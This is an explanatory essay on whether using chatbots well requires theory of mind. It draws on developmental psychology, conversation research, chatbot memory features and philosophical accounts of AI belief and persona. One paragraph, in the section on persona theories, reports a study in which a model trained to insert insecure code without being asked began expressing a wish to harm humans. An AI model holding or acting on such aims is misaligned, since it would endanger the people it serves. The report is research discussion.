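# Does using a language model well require theory of mind?

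## What theory of mind is, and what a language model has to work with

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, knows, wants or intends, and to use this to predict or influence what that agent does. A driver uses it to guess that a cyclist has not seen the car, and a teacher uses it to guess which step of a proof the class has missed. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then mostly in young children. The term is now also used in discussions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some people get much better results from these programs than others. One explanation is that they are good at judging what information the program has or lacks and what it is likely to misinterpret, and researchers have linked that skill to theory of mind.

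### From a question about chimpanzees to a causal model

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one and tested a single animal, Sarah, with videotapes of a person struggling with practical problems. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, so we must infer them, and because a system of such inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They discussed everyday mental states, above all purpose or intention, but also knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. People can also nest these states, as in "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", though Premack and Woodruff thought that about four levels of nesting make humans uncomfortable.

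This definition requires only that the chimpanzee attribute mental states to others. Premack and Woodruff set aside whether its theory was accurate or complete. In Premack's later explanation, quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), the ape would have to look at another individual and wonder, "What does he really want?" Predicting behaviour correctly is not enough to meet the definition. An animal that has watched many people climb onto boxes may expect the next person to climb too, with no idea of what that person wants. Psychologists call this behaviour-reading, which means predicting what others will do from learned links between observable cues and actions.

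In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) define theory of mind more exactly, as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. An observer can use such a model to predict an action from beliefs and desires, or to infer the beliefs and desires that probably led to an action.

Their test scenario shows both directions. John is standing next to a closed box, and there is a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and John has beliefs about what is in them, which may be wrong. If he likes only apples, and believes that the box holds oranges and the basket apples, the forward model predicts a walk to the basket. The backward step uses Bayes' rule, here in simplified form:

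P(desire | belief, action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(desire)

Suppose an observer knows what John believes and initially considers it equally likely that he likes only apples, only oranges, or both. Her forward model gives a 95% chance that he walks to the basket if he likes only apples, 5% if he likes only oranges, and 10% if he likes both, since the nearer box would also satisfy him. (These figures are illustrative.) When John walks to the basket, her probability that he likes only apples rises from one third to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.10), or about 86%.

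Because the same causal model produces the predictions and the inferences, the two should agree. Researchers can test for that agreement as well as count right answers. Muchovej and colleagues also stress that there are many theories of mind. Children's differ from adults', other primates' differ from humans', and they vary somewhat across cultures. A machine could in principle have one that is coherent and quite unlike a person's.

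### Sally and Anne

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it from a puppet play that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

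The right answer is the basket. Four-year-olds tend to give it, while younger children tend to choose the box, where the marble really is. Leslie (2000) explains that a child who answers correctly has to take account of two mental states, Sally's desire for the marble and her belief that it is still where she left it.

The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child with no notion of belief could still predict that Sally will look there, because that is where the marble is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made this point in their comments on Premack and Woodruff's paper. The child's answer shows whether they relied on Sally's belief or on the marble's actual location only when the two lead to different predictions, as they do once Anne has moved the marble. Psychologists call any test built this way a false-belief task.

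The false belief task is a good but narrow test. Bloom and German (2000) argued in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that psychologists had relied on it too heavily. A child may fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds, because she also has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*.

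The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control experiment by Debbie Zaitchik in which Sally takes a Polaroid photograph before Anne moves the object, and the child has to say where the object will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, but it has no beliefs. Three-year-olds fail this task too, so their trouble with the original Sally task may come from having to set aside what they can see in front of them. Older autistic children tend to pass the photograph task and fail the Sally one, which Bloom and German took as a sign of a more specific difficulty with belief.

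Children too young to pass the false-belief task also show evidence of theory of mind. Bloom and German describe an experiment in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while a parent was either in the room or out of it. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards the shelf if the parent had been out of the room. They were filling in what the parent had missed, which is perhaps closer than any other finding in this literature to what someone does when deciding how much to explain to a chatbot.

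### What a language model can draw on

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can use information from two sources to do this.

One thing a language model has to work with is its training. Developers usually train the model first to predict the next token across a great deal of text, then fine-tune it to act in line with human preferences, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with feedback (Ward, 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*). The result is a very large set of numbers that holds general knowledge about the world up to some cutoff date, along with habits of answering. In ordinary use, these numbers stay the same from one conversation to the next.

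The other is the context, which is everything the model can draw on in a given exchange besides its training. It includes instructions, the conversation so far, files, stored memories and the results of tools such as web search. The prompt is the part that somebody writes for the occasion. Often a developer writes a "system prompt" that sets the task and the form of the answer, and a separate "user prompt" contains the request.

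If a fact is in neither the model's training nor the prompt, the model does not have it. For example, a user might attach a report and ask the model to shorten it "for Dana". The model has learned in training how to shorten reports, and it has the text, but it does not know who Dana is or that she has already read the first half. A colleague of the user might know both. The model will most likely shorten the report for a generic reader, and the answer may not show that anything was missing.

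Early chatbots had little context beyond the current conversation and carried nothing over to the next, but by late 2026 this is no longer normal. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory changed. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save individual facts, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that compiled memories from past chats. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the memories are stored as a prose profile with sections on topics such as work, hobbies and travel.

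OpenAI illustrates the effect with two answers to the same question. A user asks what to buy in order to use TTL, a kind of automatic flash metering, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it starts from the user's actual camera, housing and two models of flash, recommends a particular trigger for one of the flashes, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both. Because the user's wording is identical, the example shows how memory can change an answer. It doesn't show how often memory helps this much, since OpenAI chose it to promote the feature.

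Anthropic also extended Claude's memory to all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Shannon Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*. On 25 August, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that ordinary chat would share one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing over longer tasks. Claude now updates that memory during a conversation instead of afterwards. About a week earlier, Anthropic had enabled Claude to send Gmail messages and manage files in Google Drive, according to McNeal's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). OpenAI's tools can do about as much. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe tasks that start automatically when an email arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel or when a pull request changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. They also describe a browser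 that can work on some websites where the user has signed in. The software can now fetch much of what users once had to paste in.

The coverage is patchy, though. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* sets out where Claude's memory stops:

- Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and it never stores some items, such as government ID numbers.
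- "Incognito" chats add nothing to memory.
- Each project has a separate memory of its own.
- Cowork has no memory when it runs locally on the user's computer.
- On Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an owner turns it on.

Someone who told Claude about their gluten allergy last week may therefore have to mention it again today, depending on a setting they have never looked at.

Users also differ in how much they can see. The software developer Simon Willison, writing in 2025 about earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT, preferred Claude's design, in which the model looked up old chats through tool calls that appeared on the screen. ChatGPT automatically inserted details of past conversations at the start of each new one. Willison wanted to know what was going into the context so that he could better anticipate its effect on the model. Both companies now let users read and correct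 a good deal of what their systems store, but according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits users cannot see all of it. Memory has reduced what users need to supply, but it has probably also made it harder to know what the model already has, because users can no longer safely assume it has nothing about them.

### Three questions that people run together

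"Theory of mind in AI" covers three separate questions: whether the user forms a model of the language model, whether the language model forms a model of the user, and whether the language model has a mind at all.

Whether users need theory of mind is a question about people, and the evidence comes from what users do and how well it works. Whether a language model has theory of mind is a question about the software. A stored profile does not settle that question, because an address book could also hold facts such as "vegetarian, lives near San Francisco". Theory of mind in the causal sense would require the system to represent what the user believes or wants, and to use this to work out what the user will do or why they asked.

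Ward's distinction helps with the third question. Ward treats having mental states and attributing them to others as separate conditions for being a person, and many animals that people credit with beliefs and goals may do little or no attributing. Attribution without mental states is harder to make sense of. A belief about somebody else's belief is itself a belief, so a system with no beliefs could not have theory of mind in Ward's sense. Ward avoids this problem by counting a system as having beliefs when it is useful to describe it that way. Someone who rejects that approach can still ask whether a language model tracks what its user knows, but will want a term for this that doesn't imply the model has beliefs.

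Another of OpenAI's examples shows that a user's understanding of the system can vary independently of the system's record of the user. A user who has returned home to California from a trip asks ChatGPT for take-out that is still open tonight. Because the stored memory is out of date, the reply lists places to eat in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning. A user who knows about the memory feature would guess that an old note is to blame, type the name of the town and get a useful answer. A user who has never heard of the feature would be baffled. The system has the same wrong record in both cases, and only the users' understanding of the system differs. If the first user then switches memory off, as OpenAI allows, and names the town in the opening message, ChatGPT no longer draws on the old notes, though they may still be on file, and the user understands the system as well as before.

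None of this is evidence for or against the model having a mind. OpenAI's caption for the failed answer, "The model thinks the user is still in Singapore", makes the model sound like Sally, who comes back and looks in the wrong container. The facts fit equally well with a comparison to Zaitchik's Polaroid, which shows an outdated scene but has no beliefs. Under either description, the user can fix the problem by typing the name of the town.

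## The argument that writing a good prompt requires modelling the model

The user who corrected ChatGPT's out-of-date memory by typing the name of a town had to work out what the system had stored. Some teachers consider that kind of reasoning the central skill in prompting. *Writing Good Prompts*, a handout for a university course, calls theory of mind "exactly the skill required". It attributes most bad prompts to the "curse of knowledge": people find it very hard to imagine not knowing something they know. A prompt can therefore make complete sense to its writer and still leave out what the model needs. The handout recommends rereading each prompt from the model's position before sending it, with no knowledge of the project and no idea what a good answer would look like. In one example, a student types "Make it less technical." The improved version names the audience, limits the answer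 to 60 words and includes the text.

In *From bench to bot*, Requarth similarly advises scientists to treat the chatbot as a "naive collaborator". Frustrated users often hunt for a secret syntax, but Requarth thinks exact wording probably matters less than they suppose. Someone who asks for "a job description for a tech in a neurophysiology lab" will get a reasonable one, but probably not the one they need. Requarth's better prompt includes a sample job description to adapt and lists the duties, from managing mouse colonies to confocal imaging.

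Both writers are reporting experience, and neither ran a trial. Their paired prompts also differ in how much information they contain, so comparing them could show at most that adding information helps. It could not show whether the writer has to think about the model to supply the right information.

### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind the advice goes roughly like this:

1. A language model answers from its training and its context.
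2. The user knows things that matter to the request and are in neither.
3. A good answer depends on closing that gap.
4. To close it, the user must represent what the model has and what it lacks.
5. Representing that is theory of mind.

If all five are true, writing a good prompt requires theory of mind.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of context. Premise 2 is true of only some requests, and the argument applies only to those. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, for example, usually knows nothing relevant that the model lacks. Memory and connected files have also made premise 2 true less often. One heading in *Writing Good Prompts* is "The model starts from zero", which is a fair description of a chatbot with its memory switched off, but not of one that can search last month's email.

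Premise 3 needs a qualification too. Many gaps do no harm because the model's default happens to suit the user. The model can also close some gaps itself by searching the user's files or asking a question.

The argument depends most on premise 4. One objection to this premise is that templates, trial and error, and automatic prompt optimisation can all produce a good prompt with little thought about the model. Premise 5 can be doubted for a different reason, since a person can know what is in a filing cabinet without thinking it has a mind.

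### "Shorten the report as we agreed"

Suppose a charity worker has written a twelve-page report on a trial of a meal-delivery service. On Tuesday, in a long conversation with a chatbot, they settle how to shorten it for the trustees. The new version will be two pages long, start with the recommendations, keep the table of costs and omit the methods section. On Thursday they open a new conversation, attach the report and type "Shorten the report as we agreed." Memory is off, so the chatbot has no access to Tuesday's conversation.

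The model has the twelve pages, the six-word request and general knowledge of how people shorten reports. It has no information about the intended length, order or readers, or about what to keep. The words "as we agreed" indicate that an agreement exists, but the context doesn't contain its terms.

A good reply would point this out and ask. A worse one would ignore the phrase and produce a generic summary of, say, five pages, with the costs reduced to a sentence because summaries tend to drop tables. If the report also contained a section headed "Actions agreed by the steering group", the model could take "we" to mean the steering group and build the short version around those actions. Turning memory on might not help. If the system had stored a note from another project that the user likes one-page summaries with bullet points, it might apply that preference instead. Any of these summaries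 could be fluent and well organised, and a user in a hurry might send it to the trustees.

A repaired prompt could read:

> Shorten the attached report to two pages for our trustees, who will read it just before they vote on funding a second year. Put the recommendations first. Keep the cost table exactly as it is and leave out the methods section. If you have to cut anything else that could affect the vote, list it at the end.

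This version states the agreed terms without mentioning the agreement. It also says that the trustees are about to vote, which nobody typed on Tuesday because it was obvious. It leaves out British spelling, even if the user and the chatbot spent ten minutes discussing it on Tuesday, because the model can follow the spelling already used in the report. Knowing what information the model has and lacks helps the user decide what to include.

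The user could more easily fix the prompt by pasting in the whole of Tuesday's conversation. This would probably work, and the user would not have to decide which details were missing. They would need only one belief about the system, that the new conversation does not include the old one. Premise 4 still holds in this case, but only in a very weak form. How much a user has to represent about the system depends on how much context they can provide without having to select from it.

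### Needed for what?

"Requires" can mean at least three things here, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

Users can succeed without modelling the model, so the strongest version of the argument, that any success requires it, is false. Someone can ask for the boiling point of ethanol and get the right answer without considering what the model knows. Typing "shorten the report" with no thought for what the model knows can also succeed, if the user happens to want the kind of summary the model produces by default.

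A more careful claim is that users need to model the model to succeed reliably on unfamiliar tasks, meaning tasks for which they have no tested prompt and have not seen how the model tends to go wrong. Luck and habit help less on these tasks, and the user is more likely to have information that the model lacks. The five premises support this version of the claim best. It would be false if a group of users gave no thought to what information the model had and still did well on one new kind of task after another.

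The weakest claim is that modelling the model improves people's results on average. This could be true even if many people did very well by other means. The experiences described by Requarth and in the handout support this claim but not the stronger ones, although "exactly the skill required" sounds like a stronger claim.

### How far people model each other in conversation

People have long filled gaps in each other's knowledge. If they do so by representing what the other person knows, that is a good precedent for premise 4, but if they mostly manage without doing this, the word "must" in the premise looks doubtful.

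The traditional view is that speakers do represent their listener's perspective. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation is cooperative. *The Division of Labor in Communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2021) restates his idea as the claim that speakers try to avoid what would be confusing or needlessly complicated in the circumstances, and listeners expect them to. Someone who wants a stranger's help finding their dog in a busy park will ask them to look for "the little terrier with the blue collar" rather than "the dog". The psychologist Herbert Clark added that the two parties share the work and try to keep their joint effort low, relying on common ground, which is what both know and know that they share.

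Hawkins and colleagues build on a mathematical version of Grice's idea. The probability that a speaker chooses the description u for an object o is

P(u | o, C) ∝ exp{α × [log P_L(o | u, C) − cost(u)]}

Here C is the set of objects in view, P_L is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally picks the right object, and α controls how consistently the speaker goes for the best option. Suppose the listener can see four dogs. "The dog" gives them a one-in-four chance, and the natural logarithm of 1/4 is about −1.4. The longer description fits only the terrier, so its chance is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The speaker should prefer it as long as the extra words cost less than 1.4 on the same scale. (These figures are illustrative.)

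The result depends on whose view goes into C. A speaker who sees only one dog and uses their own view will always choose "the dog". Similarly, "as we agreed" picks out one set of terms in the context of Tuesday's conversation and nothing in Thursday's. This is premise 4 in mathematical form, though it describes how an ideal speaker would choose, and real speakers may choose differently.

Even the ideal speaker does not model the listener as fully as possible. Hawkins and colleagues assume that taking another person's perspective requires effort, and they find that the best policy is usually a compromise between one's own view and the partner's. How much effort one party should make depends on how much effort they expect from the other. If that carries over to chatbots, users should need to do less modelling as the software gets better at finding the information it lacks. Requarth similarly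 expects the details of prompting to matter less as AI improves.

### Keysar's experiment with the hidden candle

The psychologist Boaz Keysar has long argued that people consult their partner's view less than Grice and Clark would lead us to expect. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Keysar, Barr and colleagues seated a participant and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright grid with 16 slots. The director had a photograph of where the objects should end up and told the participant how to move them. Some slots were covered on the director's side, so only the participant could see what was in them. In one layout, the participant could see three candles, but the director could see only the two larger ones. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of those two.

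Twenty people each worked through 12 layouts while a camera on a headband tracked their gaze. A covered slot held a rival object, such as the smallest candle, in half the layouts and something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey, in the other half. The director was a research assistant following a script, which almost none of the participants guessed. Every participant had played the director for one practice round, and so had seen the grid from the other side.

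Participants looked at the covered object for an average of 420 milliseconds when it was a rival and 178 when it was not. With a rival present, they took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object (0.7 seconds by median). They reached for the object the director could not see in 23% of these trials, and moved it in 17%. When the slot held an irrelevant object, nobody reached for it. Keysar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 40 people who had put the hidden objects into the covered slots themselves. These participants still reached for or grabbed the rival in 20% of trials.

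Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes start from their own view, then use what they know about the speaker's view to correct the resulting mistake. The correction usually comes in time, since in more than three quarters of the trials nobody reached for the wrong object. But these were adults who knew what the director could see, and they still did not always use that knowledge.

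Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, attribute the errors to the scripted instructions. A real director who knows that some objects are out of sight will tend to be specific, and listeners expect this. In their online version, participants given the scripted instructions tried to move the hidden object in 43% of the critical trials. When the directors could phrase the instructions as they liked, the figure fell to 24%, and without the two most confusing pairs of objects (two hairbrushes and two erasers) it was 10%. On this reading, some listeners made errors because they were thinking about the speaker and trusted the speaker to have thought about them. This complicates Keysar's conclusion but doesn't remove the effect. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time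 language comprehension*, still find interference from conflicting views in new eye-tracking experiments.

A different criticism matters more for premise 4. In *The director task*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) points out that a participant could get a perfect score just by ignoring the covered slots, without considering what the director knows. To test this, she used small grids with one grey cell whose contents the director supposedly could not see. In some trials the director secretly could see them, and so asked for "the orange fish" where "the fish" should have been enough. Of 21 participants, 16 became suspicious, which they could hardly have done without tracking what the director ought to know. Four noticed nothing odd and reported trying to ignore the grey cell.

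Those four participants would have seemed to be taking the director's perspective in Keysar's experiment. Most people in the study did track what the director knew, but a simple rule about where to look was enough to produce the right behaviour. Similarly, a user who always states a document's audience, length and purpose could be writing good prompts by following a rule, without modelling the model.

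### The speaker's side

All of this concerns listeners, but someone who writes a prompt is in the position of the speaker, and speakers tend to think they have been clearer than they have. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Anne Henly had 40 speakers, each paired with a listener, read out ambiguous sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun" and try to get one particular meaning across. The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

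In *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, Schonwlad reports that listeners misunderstood speakers 39% of the time, and so understood them about 61% of the time, while speakers estimated their own success at 72%. Schonwlad also writes that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time, but that does not fit the other figures. The figures are consistent if speakers believed they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener misunderstood.

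Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the sessions to 37 people who knew which meaning the speaker intended. These overhearers did not overestimate the success rate, which they put at 56%, according to the Chicago Maroon. This is a problem for the handout's explanation of bad prompts. If the curse of knowledge fully explained the speakers' overconfidence, the overhearers should have been overconfident too, because they also knew the intended meaning. Keysar and Henly concluded that the act of speaking causes the overconfidence. The handout's advice still seems sound, though, because someone who rereads a prompt as if they had just received it moves from the speaker's position towards the overhearer's.

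Other evidence also suggests that speakers think about the listener late in planning what to say. In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, Keysar and Horton (1996) found that speakers seem to plan an utterance initially without tailoring it to the listener, then check the plan for anything the listener could not follow. Speakers may have little time for that check in conversation, but prompt writers can take as long as they like. Premise 4 is more plausible as a claim about this check than about how people come up with the words.

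People who are better at reading others do seem to communicate better. Markiewicz, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *It Is Not All About You*, put 350 adults into pairs of strangers for a game in which the two players saw different information and had to combine it by talking. Each player also took a test of abstract reasoning and a theory-of-mind test, with questions about what the characters in a short film believed and intended. Both partners' theory-of-mind scores predicted how many errors a pair made, but their reasoning scores did not. The result is a correlation in a sample of mostly young women at one British university. It supports the claim that theory of mind helps people communicate, but leaves open whether they could communicate without it.

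### Automatic alignment

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod explain much of successful dialogue without assuming that people model their partners. On their account, people in conversation automatically pick up each other's words and phrasing, and as their language converges, so does their understanding of the topic. If one colleague calls a document "the short version", the other will probably do so too, and neither has to consider what the other knows. Dale Barr and Keysar objected to one part of this account in 2004. According to the website of Keysar's Multilingualism and Decision-Making Lab, they disagree with Pickering and Garrod's claim that monologue lacks the automatic mechanisms at work in dialogue.

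Some experiments do show people speaking out of habit. People pronounce a word less clearly when they repeat it, which is harmless if the listener has heard it before. In *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue*, speakers described the landmarks on a map to two listeners in turn. Their words became less clear the second time, even though the second listener had never heard them. Repeated words also became less clear after a listener had said they couldn't see the landmark. The proposed explanation is that speakers rely on a fast process that depends on what they themselves know, plus a slower, optional one that draws inferences about the listener.

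Ordinary memory can even make speakers seem to choose words to suit a listener when the listener's presence has merely brought those words to mind. William Horton found that once people had come to associate a partner with certain words or kinds of object, those words came to mind more easily with that partner. The University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* describes the effect for single words, such as "banjo" with one partner and "robin" with another, and for whole categories, such as instruments and birds.

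These findings count against the idea that all successful communication depends on representing what the other party knows. They apply less to the first prompt in a new conversation, because automatic alignment needs an exchange and none has taken place yet. Alignment may even do harm, because people naturally use shorthand such as "as we agreed" after a long discussion. A colleague who remembered Tuesday's discussion would understand the phrase, but a model that hasn't been told about it would not.

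## Whether what the user models has to be a mind

Premise 5 of the argument was that representing what the model has and lacks is theory of mind. Whether that is true depends on what the user is doing when they represent it. Suppose the charity worker with the twelve-page report pauses before sending the request and thinks, "It doesn't know about the trustees' vote." They could mean this in three ways:

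- They could mean it literally. The chatbot has beliefs, and none of them is about the vote.
- They could be speaking as if. It helps them to treat the chatbot as a reader with beliefs, and they have no opinion on whether it really has any.
- They could be using shorthand. The vote is not in the chatbot's context, and that is all they mean. They have a system model, which is a set of beliefs about what the system has access to and how it behaves, with no mental states in it.

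Premise 5 is true of the literal meaning of "theory of mind" but false of the shorthand. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) makes the same distinction, using "theory of mind" for how people attribute mental states to intentional agents and "mental model" for how they understand a system or technology.

As-if attribution should count as theory of mind, even though it looks like a borderline case. Premack and Woodruff's definition doesn't require attributions to be accurate, and the Sally task depends on this. Sally is a doll and has no beliefs, but researchers still treat a child's correct answer as evidence of theory of mind. So premise 5 only requires users to attribute beliefs to the chatbot in roughly the way a child attributes them to Sally, even if they don't think it has a mind. It remains open whether users have to do this or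 could manage with a system model.

### Dennett's three stances

The usual starting point is Daniel Dennett's account of when mental vocabulary is worth using. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses a thing's materials and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, the predictor ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the design no longer helps and the predictor has to go back to physics.

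The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. Someone using it works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute to the system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For a chatbot, "experience" would have to mean its training and its context, so the rule is very close to the advice to reread a prompt from the model's position. The predictions are often imprecise. In chess, the stance seldom identifies an opponent's next move, but it cuts a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Similarly, the charity worker can't use it to predict the wording of the summary, but may be able to predict that the summary is likely to reduce the costs to a sentence.

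We could apply this strategy to anything, even a lectern. We could say that it stays put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this explanation doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict before. He contrasts it with a woman who says on the phone that her caller is coming home early with the boss and should pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and they would miss that many other routes would have ended the same way.

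In 1981, Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance really is a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one. He thought that trying to separate real believers from things we merely find it handy to treat as believers would be endless work. Most people who borrow the idea claim less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, describes the stance as a practical strategy with no metaphysical implications. If Dennett is right, the literal and as-if meanings of "it doesn't know about the vote" are much closer than they look.

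Many philosophers disagree. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) calls views like Dennett's "shallow" because they define belief by how a whole system tends to respond. "Deep" theories require internal states that represent the world and help to cause behaviour. Language models might have such states. In *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue from research on the models' inner workings that they satisfy key conditions in several theories of representation. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires, though it grants that people can gain knowledge from the models' outputs.

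In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets this dispute aside by describing chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can sensibly be interpreted as believing it, whether or not the system has real beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that this is a stipulation, which Chalmers readily admits, but it gives as-if attribution a precise name. Chalmers also thinks that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation, rather than as the underlying model or the hardware. On that view, the charity worker who opened a new conversation on Thursday was talking to an entity that did not exist on Tuesday.

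### Playing a part

Users can also keep the mental vocabulary but apply it to a character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a language model continues text. If the text begins as a script in which a helpful assistant talks to a user, a good continuation is whatever that assistant would say next. They suggest thinking of the chatbot as playing this part. Users can then talk about what the character believes without attributing beliefs to the neural network.

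Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot look anything up and whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. If it names France as the reigning champions, they deny that it literally believes this. They say it is playing a truthful person who was well informed in 2018, when France won. As with the out-of-date note about Singapore, the user's remedy is the same whether the model believes the claim or is playing someone who does.

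They also think the comparison with an actor is too simple, because an actor knows the part in advance. Following a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, they describe the model as a simulator that maintains many possible characters and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but a chatbot may choose nothing and just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. A user who assumed it had one object in mind would not expect that. The effect is easy to remove, for instance by letting the model record its choice in hidden notes, and many current models already write hidden reasoning before they answer.

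If the model is a simulator, the prompt also affects which character replies. The blog post *ChatGPT as responding to markers of 'intelligence'*, by Mark Carrigan, collects some advice about this from 2023. One user was "pretty sure" that ChatGPT estimated his IQ and chose its answers accordingly. The newsletter Carrigan quotes replied that a system trained to predict text will match any tone, and that matching intelligence is only a special case of this. The first explanation treats the chatbot as forming an opinion of its user and the second treats it as a system that predicts text, but both lead to the same advice, which is to write like someone who knows the subject.

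Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before fine-tuning, and said it was unclear how well the picture would apply after it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, argue that it largely still applies. On their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

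Some of their evidence is hard to explain without thinking about character. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm humans. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is only following instructions.

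Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, then apologised and changed its answer to yes. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor struggling with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any odd result can count as a bad performance. They say they do not know how complete the theory is. For a user, thinking about the character seems more useful for predicting what the chatbot will attempt than how it will fail.

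### Six cases, from a thermostat to a chatbot

Jonathan Bennett makes Dennett's test more precise in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He thinks attributing wants and beliefs is useful when it unites behaviour that has no single mechanical explanation. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, but in each case it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it.

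A thermostat fails this test because saying it "thinks the room is too cold" doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing that it switches the boiler on below 18 degrees. Dennett points out that the same device could regulate the water level in a tank, so its supposed beliefs about temperature depend on what it is connected to.

An old-fashioned keyword search engine is similar. Someone who types "jaguar" and gets pages about cars may complain that the engine thinks they want to buy a car. If they know that it matches words and favours popular pages, they can predict the same result, and they also know to add "rainforest" to find pages about the animal.

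A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, has to handle input that looks ambiguous. In C, an "else" that follows two nested "if" statements belongs to the nearer one, even if the indentation suggests the other. A programmer who knows this rule can predict the result every time, though they may still say that the compiler "thought" the else went with the inner if. If they instead asked what a sympathetic reader would make of the indentation, they would get it wrong.

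Mental vocabulary starts to be useful with a dog. A dog that has watched its owner shut a ball in a cupboard may scratch at the door, bark, fetch the owner or lie down and wait. The owner can explain all of these by saying that the dog wants the ball and thinks it's in the cupboard, and has no other practical way to explain them all. Explaining what a new colleague does takes more mental vocabulary still. If they missed Tuesday's discussion and receive the message "Shorten the report as we agreed", what they do may depend on whether they think they are supposed to know already what was agreed. If they are embarrassed to ask, they might guess, or quietly check with someone who was there.

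Frankish considers using each of Dennett's stances to predict what a chatbot will say. The physical stance is hopeless because the network has billions of parameters. The design stance lets us predict that the chatbot will give a suitable reply, but not which reply. If it were trained in a language we can't read, we would know just as much about its design but have no idea what it was going to say. Frankish concludes that the intentional stance looks like the only practicable one, though he also argues that language models have only a narrow range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

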